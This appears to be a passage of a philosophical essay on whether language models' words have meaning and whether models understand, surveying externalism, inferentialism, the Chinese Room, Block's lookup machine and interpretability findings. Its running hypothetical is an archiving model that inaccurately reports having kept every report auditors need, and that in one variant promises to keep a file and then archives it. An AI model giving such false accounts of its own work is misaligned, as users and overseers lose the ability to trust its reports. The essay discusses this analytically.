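Suppose the company's financial year ends in June, and the employee writes "last year's reports" to mean those from the last financial year. Her words could also refer to the last calendar year. As with Malik's height, her intention determines what she said, and the model has to identify that intention.

When the model follows an instruction, it starts, in Bender and Koller's terms, with the expression e and has to recover the intention i. When it reports back, it would have to start with an intention of its own and choose an expression that fits it. A system could do one of these tasks without being able to do the other. For example, a clerk who silently moves the right files recovers the employee's intention without trying to tell her anything, and the octopus has intentions of his own without recovering A's.

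Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion about outputs therefore doesn't settle whether the model understood the instruction. The instruction gets its meaning from the employee and would have it even if every word the model produced were meaningless. Their second premise matters here, because they deny that models have even implicit beliefs about what words mean. If they are right, the model didn't work out which year she meant, but moved the right files because its training had produced statistical tendencies that happened to fit her intention.

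An interpretationist would say that the model recovered her intention if a belief about what she wanted best explains its behaviour. We can test this by changing the evidence about her while keeping her instruction the same. If the folders are labelled by financial year, the model should choose the financial year, even if "last year" more often means the calendar year in ordinary text. If it also finds an email in which she complains about clutter "from January to December", it should switch to the calendar year. A model that passed many such tests would be responding to what she meant and not just to her wording, even if it didn't want to tell her anything.

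The model might also ask, "Do you mean the calendar year or the financial year?" To ask this for the right reason, it would have to distinguish two things she could have intended. The question would fit Grice's pattern, since she would answer it because she recognised that the model wanted an answer. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that she is only treating the words as a question. But if the model then waited for her reply and used it to choose the files, that would be better evidence than the wording of the question that it had been trying to find out what she meant.

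## Meaning fixed by public language

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the archiving model's sentence, "I have left every report the auditors still need," has no literal meaning, because the model lacked the intentions that meaning requires. Many other philosophers hold that words get their meaning from the history and practices of the people who use them. If they are right, the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is false, whatever was going on inside the model.

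### Deference and causal history

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. When he said "elm", he was still talking about elms, because other speakers in his community could tell the trees apart and he used the word as they did. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Someone names a baby, and the name passes from speaker to speaker, so that even people who know almost nothing about the person can use it to refer to him. Both views are forms of externalism, which holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

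Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use externalism against the argument that a model can't refer to anything because it receives only strings of symbols. People don't refer to things by having particular beliefs about them, experiences of them or abilities to deal with them, which are what models most plausibly lack. They refer by having the right history. A word in a model's output would therefore refer to a thing on two conditions:

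1. The word has a history of use that leads back to the thing.
2. The model's use of the word belongs to that history.

The model's word "auditors" meets the condition about history. People wrote about auditors because there were auditors, their writing shaped the model's weights, and the weights helped to produce the word. The letter in the context links the word more directly to these particular auditors, because they wrote it. It is harder to say whether the model's use of the word belongs to this history. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald report in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that, for Mandelkern and Linzen, this depends on whether models "belong to our speech community".

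Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference can replace intentions, because deferring to other speakers itself requires an intention. Kripke's own account gives them some support. He imagined someone who hears the name "Napoleon", likes it and gives it to his pet aardvark. A chain of uses connects the pet's name with the emperor, but it refers to the aardvark. Kripke therefore required each new speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the people he learned it from.

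The aardvark example shows that an intention can break the chain, but it doesn't show that the chain breaks when nobody intends anything. An externalist could say that a word keeps its reference until someone gives it a new one, though a parrot's "Napoleon" would then refer to the emperor. Anyone who finds this absurd needs a stricter test of who belongs to a speech community, and an intention to use words as other people do is an obvious candidate. Leighton adds that causal theories must explain how a word's connection with a thing passes from the people who saw the thing, through speakers and texts, to statistical training without "washing out".

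### Producers and consumers of names

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, proposes to judge models by theories of linguistic content instead of the theories of mental content that he thinks much of the debate wrongly applies. He doubts that models meet the conditions for having mental states with content, because predicting missing words doesn't give a system any function directed at the world. A model trained on an invented language whose words stood for nothing could predict the next word just as well. But people deal with models through language, and someone who uses a language relies on a system that already has meaning.

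He reconciles his view with Grice's by borrowing an argument from the philosopher Emma Borg. People may have needed intentions to establish the convention for what "archive" means, but it doesn't follow that anyone needs them to use the word once the convention exists.

One of his two theories comes from Gareth Evans, who objected to Kripke's requirement with the example of Madagascar. The name once applied to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo is supposed to have mistaken it for the name of the island. Later speakers intended to refer to whatever earlier speakers had referred to, yet they refer to the island. Evans concluded that a name belongs to a practice in which a community associates a body of information with the name. Some members of the community, the producers, deal directly with the thing named, can recognise it, and add new information about it to the practice. Consumers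 only draw on the information, as everyone alive today does with "Aristotle", but they still use the name in the full sense.

A consumer must have absorbed enough of this information and be able to use it. Grindrod argues that models meet this condition because they answer questions about what a name stands for, and can rephrase and expand their answers. Even early models could identify "Barbara" as a person, "the UK" as a place and "the NHS" as an organisation in a sentence about Barbara coming to Britain to work. He concludes that models use names meaningfully but only as consumers, so they depend on people to keep the names linked to what they stand for.

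This understates what the archiving model can do. It can open the inventory report, count the pages and tell the employee something about the report that nobody has written down. It looks more like a producer when it uses file names, although it is still a consumer of the auditors' names.

Evans required speakers to show that they intended to take part in a particular naming practice, and Grindrod has to drop this requirement. Evans included it because one name can belong to several practices. If two of the auditors are called Smith, something has to determine which of them the model's "Smith" refers to. Grindrod mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events, such as how the conversation continues, can determine this. If the model went on to discuss the Smith who signed the letter, its earlier "Smith" would have referred to her. This doesn't settle the reference when the conversation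 stops immediately. Grindrod also admits that "this" and "that" are difficult, because theories that don't rely on the speaker's intention usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what stands out in a scene, and models have little access to these.

### The functions of words

The other theory Grindrod draws on is Ruth Millikan's, which explains meaning by function. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped animals survive by doing so, and it keeps this function even when it fails. Similarly, people keep using a word or grammatical form because it has effects that suit both speakers and hearers. According to Millikan, declarative sentences have the function of giving hearers true beliefs. They do this by corresponding to states of affairs, as a bee's dance guides other bees to nectar by corresponding to the nectar's location.

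On this theory, the model's sentence about the reports means something if its words and grammar descend from uses that people repeated because of their function, and if that function helps to explain why the words occur on this occasion. If so, the sentence corresponds to a state of affairs in which every report the auditors need is still in the folder. No such state of affairs exists, so the sentence is false, just as a bee's dance is wrong when it sends other bees to an empty field.

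The explanation requirement excludes the ant whose trail happens to look like writing, since nobody's use of words explains the trail. Grindrod thinks it also excludes a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one, because the program captures very little of why people use words. But a large model captures many of the factors that led people to use a word in one place and not another.

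The requirement less clearly excludes parrots. People say "hello" because it works as a greeting, and their parrot says it because they do, so the greeting function also helps to explain the parrot's "hello". Grindrod began by asking whether models belong with the parrot or with ordinary speakers. He could separate models from parrots by saying that a model responds to the function itself, because it produces "hello" where a greeting would be useful. But this is a claim about the model's dispositions, so meaning would no longer depend only on the history of the words.

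Millikan's theory also applies to the hearer. People keep giving instructions because instructions often get things done, so a model that follows them helps keep the practice of instructing models going. But a vending machine that responds to its buttons also helps keep people pressing them, and this doesn't show that it understands anything.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make a related objection to Grindrod's use of Millikan. They argue that even if Millikan's theory is true and applies to language models, it leaves open whether models connect words with the world intentionally, so it can't justify attributing mental properties to them. Grindrod can accept this because he separates linguistic content from mental content. The objection does count against anyone who infers from a model's meaningful sentences that it has a mind.

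### Copies of meaningful words

Lederman and Mahowald examine a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, models have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they pass on what people have written, as libraries and printing presses do. The word "Shakespeare" in a photocopied biography refers to the poet because it is a copy of a word the biographer wrote. It would refer to him even if the page had blown into the photocopier. Lederman and Mahowald call meaning inherited this way derivative, and they call the meaning of words that come directly from an agent basic.

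Models also write sentences that nobody has written before, so their meaning can't come from copying whole sentences. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler machines, on which they reach these verdicts:

| Machine | Are its words meaningful? | Are its sentences meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| Photocopier | Yes | Yes |
| Program that copies single words from a text at random | Yes | No |
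| Program that chooses each word by the word before it | Yes | Probably not, beyond short phrases |
| Program that replaces the names in a sentence with other names | Yes | Yes |

The program that replaces names might turn "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The result is false and perhaps new, but it is meaningful because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. The program that copies single words might produce the same sentence, but only by chance.

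Preserving grammar isn't enough in general, since a sentence can be grammatical and still be nonsense. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model has to preserve intelligibility. A string of words is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. To test whether a model preserves this, they ask what it would write after different kinds of training. Models trained on intelligible text overwhelmingly write intelligible text, but they would write gibberish if trained on gibberish. So the words in a model's new sentences inherit their meanings from earlier uses, and the sentences inherit whatever makes those words intelligible together from the model's training text.

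The archiving model's sentence easily counts as intelligible. False sentences can be intelligible, and intelligibility requires only that someone could understand the sentence, whether or not the model can. Grindrod goes further and argues that models without beliefs or intentions can use words meaningfully in their own right, whereas Lederman and Mahowald define basic meaning as something only agents can have.

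### Names that a model invents

Lederman and Mahowald think that new names are a serious problem for the view that models only transmit meaning. In one example, GPT-4 was told to choose a historical figure, invent a name for him and state some facts about him. It used "Marion Starlight" for Robespierre, and described someone who attacked the French monarchy in a pamphlet, took part in the Reign of Terror and died by execution. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have inherited this reference from the training text, where nobody had used it for him. In a harder case, a model makes a picture out of typed characters, names the parts and then describes the picture using those names. Nobody could have used the names for those parts before, because the parts didn't exist until the model drew them.

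A defender of bibliotechnism could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- **The people who rated responses in training.** Models that never had this training could probably perform the task well enough for their names to have an equal claim to refer.
- **The developers.** Someone who makes a thermometer intends its numbers to stand for temperatures, including ones that nobody has ever thought about. But two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if the names referred in the first case and not in the second.
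- **The user.** A program that picks words at random might happen to produce the same instruction, with no user behind it. Lederman and Mahowald think the name in the response would still refer to Robespierre.
- **The reader.** Suppose frogs evolved to make a noise like the English word "rain" on nights before it rained. People could learn about the weather from the noise, but it wouldn't be a word.

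Lederman and Mahowald consider the appeal to readers the most promising, though it needs a way to count a model's names as meaningful without also counting the frog's croak. If models have intentions, as interpretationists may hold, they can introduce names as people do, and there is no puzzle. Lederman and Mahowald therefore treat new names as some evidence that models have intentions. They also have some sympathy for the more modest position that most of a model's text has derivative meaning but its new names don't refer.

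Another reply would extend Lederman and Mahowald's own account. English has a convention for introducing names, as in "I'll call the largest one Kestrel." If a model's words inherit their ordinary meanings, this sentence should inherit its ordinary effect of making "Kestrel" a name for the largest one. Suppose the archiving model puts the three remaining reports in a new folder and writes, "The auditors' reports are in a folder called Kestrel." An existing convention introduces the new name, and the computer's file system also connects it with the folder. "Marion Starlight" is harder to explain this way, since the response never stated whom the name stood for. Lederman and Mahowald could also answer that, on standard theories, a sentence introduces a name only if someone intends it to. Even so, an invented name is weaker evidence of an intention when an existing convention could establish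 what the name refers to.

### Moves within and beyond language

Whereas all these accounts begin with how words are connected to things, inferentialists begin with what people are entitled to say and do once someone has said something. Wilfrid Sellars described three kinds of move in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). A clerk moves from perception to language when he sees a gap on the shelf and says, "The inventory report is gone." He moves within language when he infers "this report must stay" from "the auditors need this report". He moves from language to action when he says "I'll put it back" and does so.

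Robert Brandom developed this into a theory of meaning in *Making It Explicit* (1994). Someone could train a parrot to squawk "red" whenever it saw something red. But the parrot couldn't infer that the thing was coloured or that it wasn't green, so for Brandom its squawk wouldn't express the concept of red. Someone who makes an assertion also commits herself to what follows from it, and other people can ask for her reasons. They keep track of what she has committed herself to and what she is entitled to claim, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

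Arai and Tsugawa (*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, 2024) argue that inferentialism suits language models because it doesn't start from intentions or other mental states. They rely especially on what Sellars called material inference, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". People treat this inference as good without adding the premise that all apples are fruit, though a logician might insist on it. Models likewise learn from text which sentences support which others, without anyone programming in rules of logic.

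Their argument is about models that handle only text. They acknowledge that such models fit a version of inferentialism that leaves out perception, which isn't the version Brandom accepts. The archiving model is a better candidate for his version because it goes from a tool result to a sentence about the folder, from one sentence to another, and from a sentence to a command that moves a file.

But these moves cast doubt on another of their claims, that models are best understood without reference to the world. They point out that if developers changed "apples are red" to "apples are rainbow-coloured" throughout the training text, the model would probably repeat the falsehood. A child who had never seen an apple would also repeat it if everyone told her so. She could correct it by looking at an apple, and the archiving model can likewise correct some of its sentences by checking the archive.

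Arai and Tsugawa conclude that the correctness of a conversational model's responses depends on agreement with the people or other models that evaluate them. Blackburn's objection to a community's standard also applies here, because the inventory report was in the archive even while the employee was satisfied with the model's answer.

They also mention Rebecca Kukla and Mark Lance's complaint that Brandom treats assertion as the most basic use of language. The complaint matters here because the exchange about the archive began with an instruction. An inferentialist can say that the instruction entitles the employee to expect certain actions, but then the move from language to action matters as much as any inference between sentences.

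### Answering for what one says

Even a model that made all the moves Sellars describes might not be responsible for them in the way Brandom requires. Arai and Tsugawa compare the bad ratings a response receives in training to the sanctions a community uses to enforce its norms. But a bad rating only makes similar responses less likely. It doesn't require the model to give a reason or take anything back.

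Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that models can't perform speech acts, which are things a person does in speaking, such as asserting, promising or ordering. He reasoned that speech acts are actions, that actions require intentions, and that models have none. His explanation draws on Kant's distinction between organisms and artefacts. Even a very simple organism works to maintain itself, whereas a model is a mechanism that people built, with no goals of its own.

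The explanation is open to doubt, because it isn't clear why only something that maintains itself could try to tell someone something. An interpretationist would judge whether the model has the intention by its behaviour, not by whether it is alive. But speech acts plausibly do require intentions, and a defender of public meaning can accept this. J. L. Austin distinguished producing words as words of a language from asserting something with them, and the model may have done only the first.

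*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) reaches Gubelmann's conclusion by a different argument. It argues that models can't learn or understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires a causal theory of them, and that performing speech acts requires understanding other minds. The premise about causes draws on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing that two things go together and intervening to change one of them to see what happens to the other. This is a reasonable worry about training on text alone, but it is less convincing for a model that moves a file, lists the folder again and finds the file gone, since the model has changed something and received the result.

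Denying that models perform speech acts leaves a practical problem. Suppose the model writes, "I promise to leave the tax report where it is," and then archives the report. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* points out that speech acts such as promises always create commitments to someone. It argues that treating the chatbot as someone else's proxy doesn't explain who bears these commitments, and that responsibility seems to belong to the chatbot itself. So either chatbots don't speak, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility.

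Leighton avoids some of this by distinguishing responsiveness to norms from ownership of them. A model is responsive if it adjusts and repairs what it writes in ways that keep a conversation working. It would own the norms if it treated its claims as commitments for which others could hold it accountable. Leighton thinks models are already responsive, and that this is enough for them to take part in linguistic practice without being responsible speakers.

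The archiving model could withdraw its claim, cite the letter and bring back the inventory report. A clerk would do the same, but the employee would trust him less next week, and he would have a reason to care about that. She may trust the model less too, but if the software saves nothing, next week's conversation will contain no record of the mistaken claim.

### Patterns of use and what they leave out

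Durt, Fuchs and Froese, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, attribute models' fluency to the patterns in human language. They argue that much of meaning lies in the common ways people use words, and that models reproduce the statistical outline of these patterns, including their clichés and biases. A model can therefore write meaningful-looking text without having, or even imitating, the mental capacities of the people who wrote the original texts. But written words are only part of language use. When people speak, their conscious experience interacts with anticipations they aren't aware of, and they constantly rearrange existing patterns, as if making a collage.

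Near the start of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein describes a language made up of a builder's orders. The builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one. A transcript would contain the word but not the slab, which is why Grindrod warns that a collection of texts gives an impoverished picture of use in Wittgenstein's sense. Training on the results of actions supplies some of what the transcript omits, because a model that learns to archive files by doing it gets both the order and its result. The model would still lack the experience that Durt and colleagues consider part of how people produce language.

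### From sentence meaning to understanding

If any of these accounts succeeds, the employee can say that the model's sentence was false, not merely that it misled her. But she would still know little about whether the model understood her instruction. A printed notice that reads "Closed on Mondays" understands nothing, yet it has a meaning and is false if it is out of date.

Accounts based on deference show especially clearly that a speaker can use a meaningful sentence without fully understanding it. Suppose someone told Putnam to cut down the elm and leave the beech. He could repeat the instruction, and his words would refer to the right trees, but he might well cut down the wrong one. His community can fix what "elm" refers to without enabling him to act on the word. Similarly, the history of the word "auditors" might explain what the model's word refers to, but not how the model came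 to leave three of the right reports in the folder.

Brandom's account requires more of the speaker. In his view, grasping a concept means knowing how to use it in giving and asking for reasons. If the archiving model met all his conditions, it would understand the word "archive" in addition to producing meaningful sentences containing it. But it would also have to answer for those sentences, which is the condition it is least likely to meet.

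## Understanding as internal organisation

A printed notice has a meaning but understands nothing. Unlike the notice, the archiving model does a great deal of internal processing before it responds. Many philosophers think that understanding depends on what happens inside a system, and that a system could therefore respond perfectly to every instruction without understanding any of them.

### The Chinese Room

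In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room with a supply of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle says that he would still understand no Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand it either, because it would have nothing he lacks.

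He later set out the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are purely formal, which means that they specify what to do with symbols according to their shapes.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle's Chinese room is meant to support the premise that manipulating symbols by their shapes is not enough for understanding. Searle also aimed the argument at neural networks, as Coelho Mollo and Millière note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). A person could in principle do a language model's arithmetic by hand without learning anything about the subject of the text. For a model with a billion weights, this would take roughly a billion multiplications per token, or over 30 years at one per second.

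According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do everything in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese. However, this man would produce a correct answer if asked in Chinese what a character means, but would have no idea if asked in English. A process in his head may get right something that he can't report, so his ignorance isn't good evidence about whether that process understands Chinese.

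In the robot reply, the computer is inside a robot with a camera and moving arms, so its symbols have causal connections with things. Searle answered that some of the characters could come from the camera, and others could move the arms, without the man knowing it. He also observed that anyone who makes this reply concedes his main point, because they add something to the manipulation of symbols. A defender of the archiving model can accept this, since the model's tools connect it with actual files. The man's ignorance proves no more here than it did before, just as nobody expects one part of a clerk's brain to know that it is handling news about reports.

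### A machine that looks everything up

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation without working anything out, and said it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could fit into an hour and keep those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on.

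Nobody could build Block's machine, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block needed it only to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in a capacity to respond sensibly.

The machine could respond to corrections because it looks up the whole conversation so far. If the employee told it about the inventory report, it would find a stored conversation that continued with an apology and a command to bring the report back. Only a conversation longer than an hour would reveal that it relies on stored conversations.

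Searle's argument supports the requirement that a system's symbols be about something, and Block's supports the requirement that the system produce its responses by the right kind of processing. A system could meet either requirement without the other. If Block's machine had cameras and its stored strings were about the things in view, it would still only be looking up answers. A program that worked out from the auditors' letter which files to leave would meet the processing requirement, but Searle would say that its symbols were about nothing.

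Neither argument by itself shows that understanding requires consciousness. The man in the room is conscious the whole time but doesn't know what the characters mean. He also lacks the experience that a Chinese speaker has when reading them, but we need a further premise to conclude that his failure to understand consists in lacking that experience. Block's comparison with a toaster is about intelligence, and it would apply even if the machine were conscious while looking things up.

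### Titus's criterion

In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Titus (2024) turns the requirement about processing into a test. Under her Functioning Criterion, if a system understands, the semantic relations among its states causally explain how it functions, and this functioning typically drives both its behaviour and the changes in those states. She allows that only formal properties may have causal effects, as long as the states' contents explain why the system functions as it does. She offers this as a necessary condition and takes no position on whether understanding also requires consciousness.

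Block's machine fails the test because it only matches strings, even though its programmers chose the stored sentences for their meaning. For the archiving model, the question is whether it left three reports in place because some of its states represented them as needed by the auditors, or because of how words like "auditors" and "leave" tend to occur together.

Titus thinks that explanations of the latter kind are better for all the models she considers. Because people use words meaningfully, facts about where words occur correlate strongly with facts about what they mean. A system that tracked only the former would therefore seem to track the latter. For example, older models that represent each word as a vector can complete an analogy by arithmetic:

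x = vec(Cambodia) − vec(Switzerland) + vec(Swiss)

The word whose vector is closest to x is often "Cambodian". Titus says similarities in where the words occur are enough to explain this, without any representation of nationality. She explains summaries the same way, because texts contain cues such as "I will argue that", which a model can use without grasping the argument. Training on human feedback doesn't change her view. InstructGPT, the retrained GPT-3, was about twice as truthful as the original on one test, but she points out that nearly all the gain came from uninformative answers such as "I have no comment".

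She rejects the idea that tracking these statistics is the same as understanding. A person has to be sensitive to tables and chairs to be sensitive to their occurring together, whereas a model trained on text needs only the words. Saying that the words are enough would mean denying that people have the sensitivity to the world they seem to have.

Her argument has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on the fact that developers optimise models to predict text, and inferring from this how the models work comes close to the redescription fallacy. She also claims that the statistical explanation is simpler but, as she accepts, this is a reason to prefer it only until someone looks inside the models. She recommends experiments that change a model's internal states to see whether its behaviour changes as a semantic explanation predicts. In 2023 she knew of one such study, on the model BERT, and she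 discounted it because researchers had trained the model on hand-labelled sentences to detect the structure they then found. This is a fair objection to the claim that training a model to predict text is enough to produce understanding. The objection has less force for the archiving model, whose developers trained it in several ways. If its states track what the auditors need, it doesn't matter which stage of training produced them.

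### Meaning as a role among internal states

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. We can imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, so the concept can't be a list of the things we have called stamps. Very roughly, a stamp is whatever you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards appeared, people knew immediately that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected "stamp" with "payment".

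On this view, a model has part of the concept of archiving if its internal states relate archiving to age, storage and retrieval in the way ours do. Piantadosi and Hill think that models can learn such relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text, just as we can learn about gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study by Abdou and others in which a model trained only on text recovered the main geometry of colours, such as which are close together. They argue that meaning depends on how the states relate, so we can't determine it from a model's architecture, data or training objective.

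*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that theories of this kind traditionally require concepts to combine and support inferences, in addition to standing in relations of similarity. A model that placed "archive" near "delete" might have the geometry roughly right and still not distinguish a recoverable file from one that is gone.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that even the right inferences would not be enough. They grant that the meaning of "and" depends on three rules of inference:

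- from A and B, infer "A and B";
- from "A and B", infer A;
- from "A and B", infer B.

They also grant that a model conforms to these rules. But an AND-gate, an electronic component whose output is on exactly when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure, and nobody thinks it means anything. The rules give the meaning of "and" only if A and B stand for propositions, which can be true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's outputs express propositions, so they conclude that its "and" doesn't express conjunction.

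The objection shows that structure alone doesn't settle what a system's states are about. This would be a serious problem for Piantadosi and Hill if they thought reference was irrelevant, but they say only that it is an optional part of a concept's role. Links to the world can select one interpretation of a structure. For example, the relations among the four compass directions stay the same if we swap north with south and clockwise with anticlockwise, but someone who learns which way a single street runs can tell the two versions apart. Piantadosi and Hill cite a similar finding by Patel and Pavlick, in which language models needed only a few examples to align their structure with the real one.

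### How a vector could be about something

Coelho Mollo and Millière start from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, about a system that has to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. When it looks up a word, it finds only more Chinese words. The same problem arises for language models, because the vectors they calculate with seem to be connected only with text and other vectors.

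They distinguish five things called grounding, and argue that the problem concerns referential grounding, the connection between an internal state and what it is about. They think some models have this connection because of the models' causal history, especially when developers have trained them on human feedback. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain the idea in terms of functions. Training is a kind of selection, so it can give a state the function of representing something, as natural selection can for a state in a frog. It is then an error if the state becomes active in response to something else.

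Suppose the developers had rewarded the archiving model whenever the files it left unarchived matched what some auditors needed. Training would have strengthened an internal state that tracked which files the auditors needed, because that state helped to earn the reward. When the state took the wrong value for the inventory report, it would have failed at its function. This training history gives the model a standard of correctness without any communicative intention. However, if every letter in training had been under three pages long, the same history would fit the three-page rule just as well, and archiving the inventory report might not be an error.

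Surprisingly, Coelho Mollo and Millière's account implies that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of grounding. A model trained only on text may have it, while one also trained on images may not. The robot reply to Searle was therefore roughly right about the importance of a system's connections to the world, but a camera helps only if it gives the system's states the right history. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, and they think it unlikely that grounded states are enough for understanding.

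### Three tiers of understanding

Whether a particular model has states of this kind is partly an empirical question, as *Agentic Large Language Models* reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick arguing in 2023. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by working out how a trained network computes its outputs. Beckmann and Queloz organise their findings around the idea that understanding consists in grasping connections. They distinguish three tiers:

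- Conceptual understanding connects different manifestations of one thing, such as its names in different languages.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects things with the facts about them, and keeps track as the facts change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that covers them all.

Their main evidence for conceptual understanding comes from features. As a network processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that defines a point in a space with many dimensions. According to a widely used hypothesis, a feature is a direction in this space, and the further the point lies in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the feature. A layer can hold more features than it has units because the directions can overlap slightly. To separate the features, researchers train a second network to re-express the activations using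 only a few active units from a very large set, then check which texts make each unit most active.

In 2024 Templeton and others used this method on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and it activated most strongly only when the bridge was present. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it said, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge," whereas the unaltered model had said that it had no physical form.

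This shows that the feature affects what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the feature does at its usual strength, because such a large increase could have effects the feature never normally has.

### Changing a board inside a model

The best evidence for state-of-the-world understanding comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show which discs are now black.

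In 2023 Li and others trained a small language model on such lists, without showing it a board or the rules. It produced legal moves even in games with an opening they had left out of training. Games with that opening make up a quarter of all possible games. To find out how the model did this, they trained probes, which are separate programs that learn to predict something from a network's activations. The probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white, with error rates as low as 1.7%.

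Nanda and others then found that a much simpler probe was enough, as long as it looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This kind of probe calculates

score = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a direction that the probe has learned, and b is a fixed number. The product w · x measures how far the activations lie in that direction. A probe for one feature takes a positive score to mean that the feature is present, while these probes compared three directions for each square and chose the one with the highest score.

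Recovering the board from the activations may not show that the model understands it. An expert could recover the positions of jet streams from a climate model's numbers, but we wouldn't say that the climate model understands jet streams. Both teams therefore altered the activations. Li's team changed a disc from black to white on the internal board, and Nanda's team erased a disc. The model then produced moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal in the actual game.

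The list of moves had not changed, so nothing in the text explains why the new moves fitted the altered board. We can explain it if the model works out legal moves from a record of the position. This comes close to what Titus asked for. However, the model seemed to rely less on this record in the last few moves of a game, perhaps because simple rules of thumb were enough by then. Othello is also a tiny, closed world compared with an office.

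### From memorised sums to a rule

Beckmann and Queloz illustrate principled understanding with a small network that Nanda and others trained in 2023 to add numbers modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on all other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it suddenly got nearly all of those other sums right too.

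When the researchers examined the network, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. It scores each possible answer c to a + b by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k, which is how many times faster the angle turns. For 55 + 71, the answer 13 makes every term equal to 1, the highest possible value. When k is 1, the answer 14 does almost as well, with about 0.998. When k is 40, it gets only −0.61. Combining several values of k therefore singles out the right answer.

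At various points in training, the researchers disabled the parts of the network that do this calculation and measured how well it performed from memory alone. They also tested the calculation with everything else disabled. These tests showed that the calculation had formed before the sudden improvement, which came as training removed the memorised answers. Developers had penalised large weights, so the network did better by keeping one compact method than by keeping thousands of separate sums.

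The network in effect started like Block's machine and then replaced its table with a procedure. It answered the training examples correctly both before and after, so only examining its internal workings or testing it on new sums could reveal the change.

### Removing what a model has memorised

Large models don't discard their memorised material so neatly. In 2025 Merullo and others looked for a way to separate it from the rest. They measured how much a model's average error rises when its weights change. Near the end of training, a small change δ in a weight raises the error by roughly

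½ × h × δ²

where h is the curvature. If δ is 0.1, a curvature of 10 gives an increase of 0.05, and a curvature of 0.01 gives an increase of only 0.00005. Weights that the model uses for many different inputs have a high average curvature. If it uses a weight only for one memorised passage, changing that weight does great damage there, but the damage almost vanishes in the average.

According to Beckmann and Queloz, Merullo and others found that the components of the models differed drastically in curvature. When they removed the components with low curvature, the models became much worse at reciting training text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text they were given. Merullo and others concluded that they had separated reusable structure from recitation.

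The archiving model's task is more like answering questions about a text, since the facts it needs are in the auditors' letter. If its performance survived the same operation, it would be hard to argue that it was repeating memorised exchanges about auditors. But the operation removed much of the models' ability to answer factual questions along with their recitation. Beckmann and Queloz count a stored connection between Marie Curie and physics as understanding of the state of the world, yet the line between knowing a fact and having memorised a sentence may be less clear inside a model than the three tiers suggest.

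Beckmann and Queloz themselves call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs one process that estimates the sum at about 92 and others that work out the last digit, and together these yield 95. Less reliable mechanisms can also override more reliable ones. Researchers found that some models have a mechanism that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but these models were still less likely to accept a valid argument if it included the claim that apples are institutions.

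### What interventions leave open

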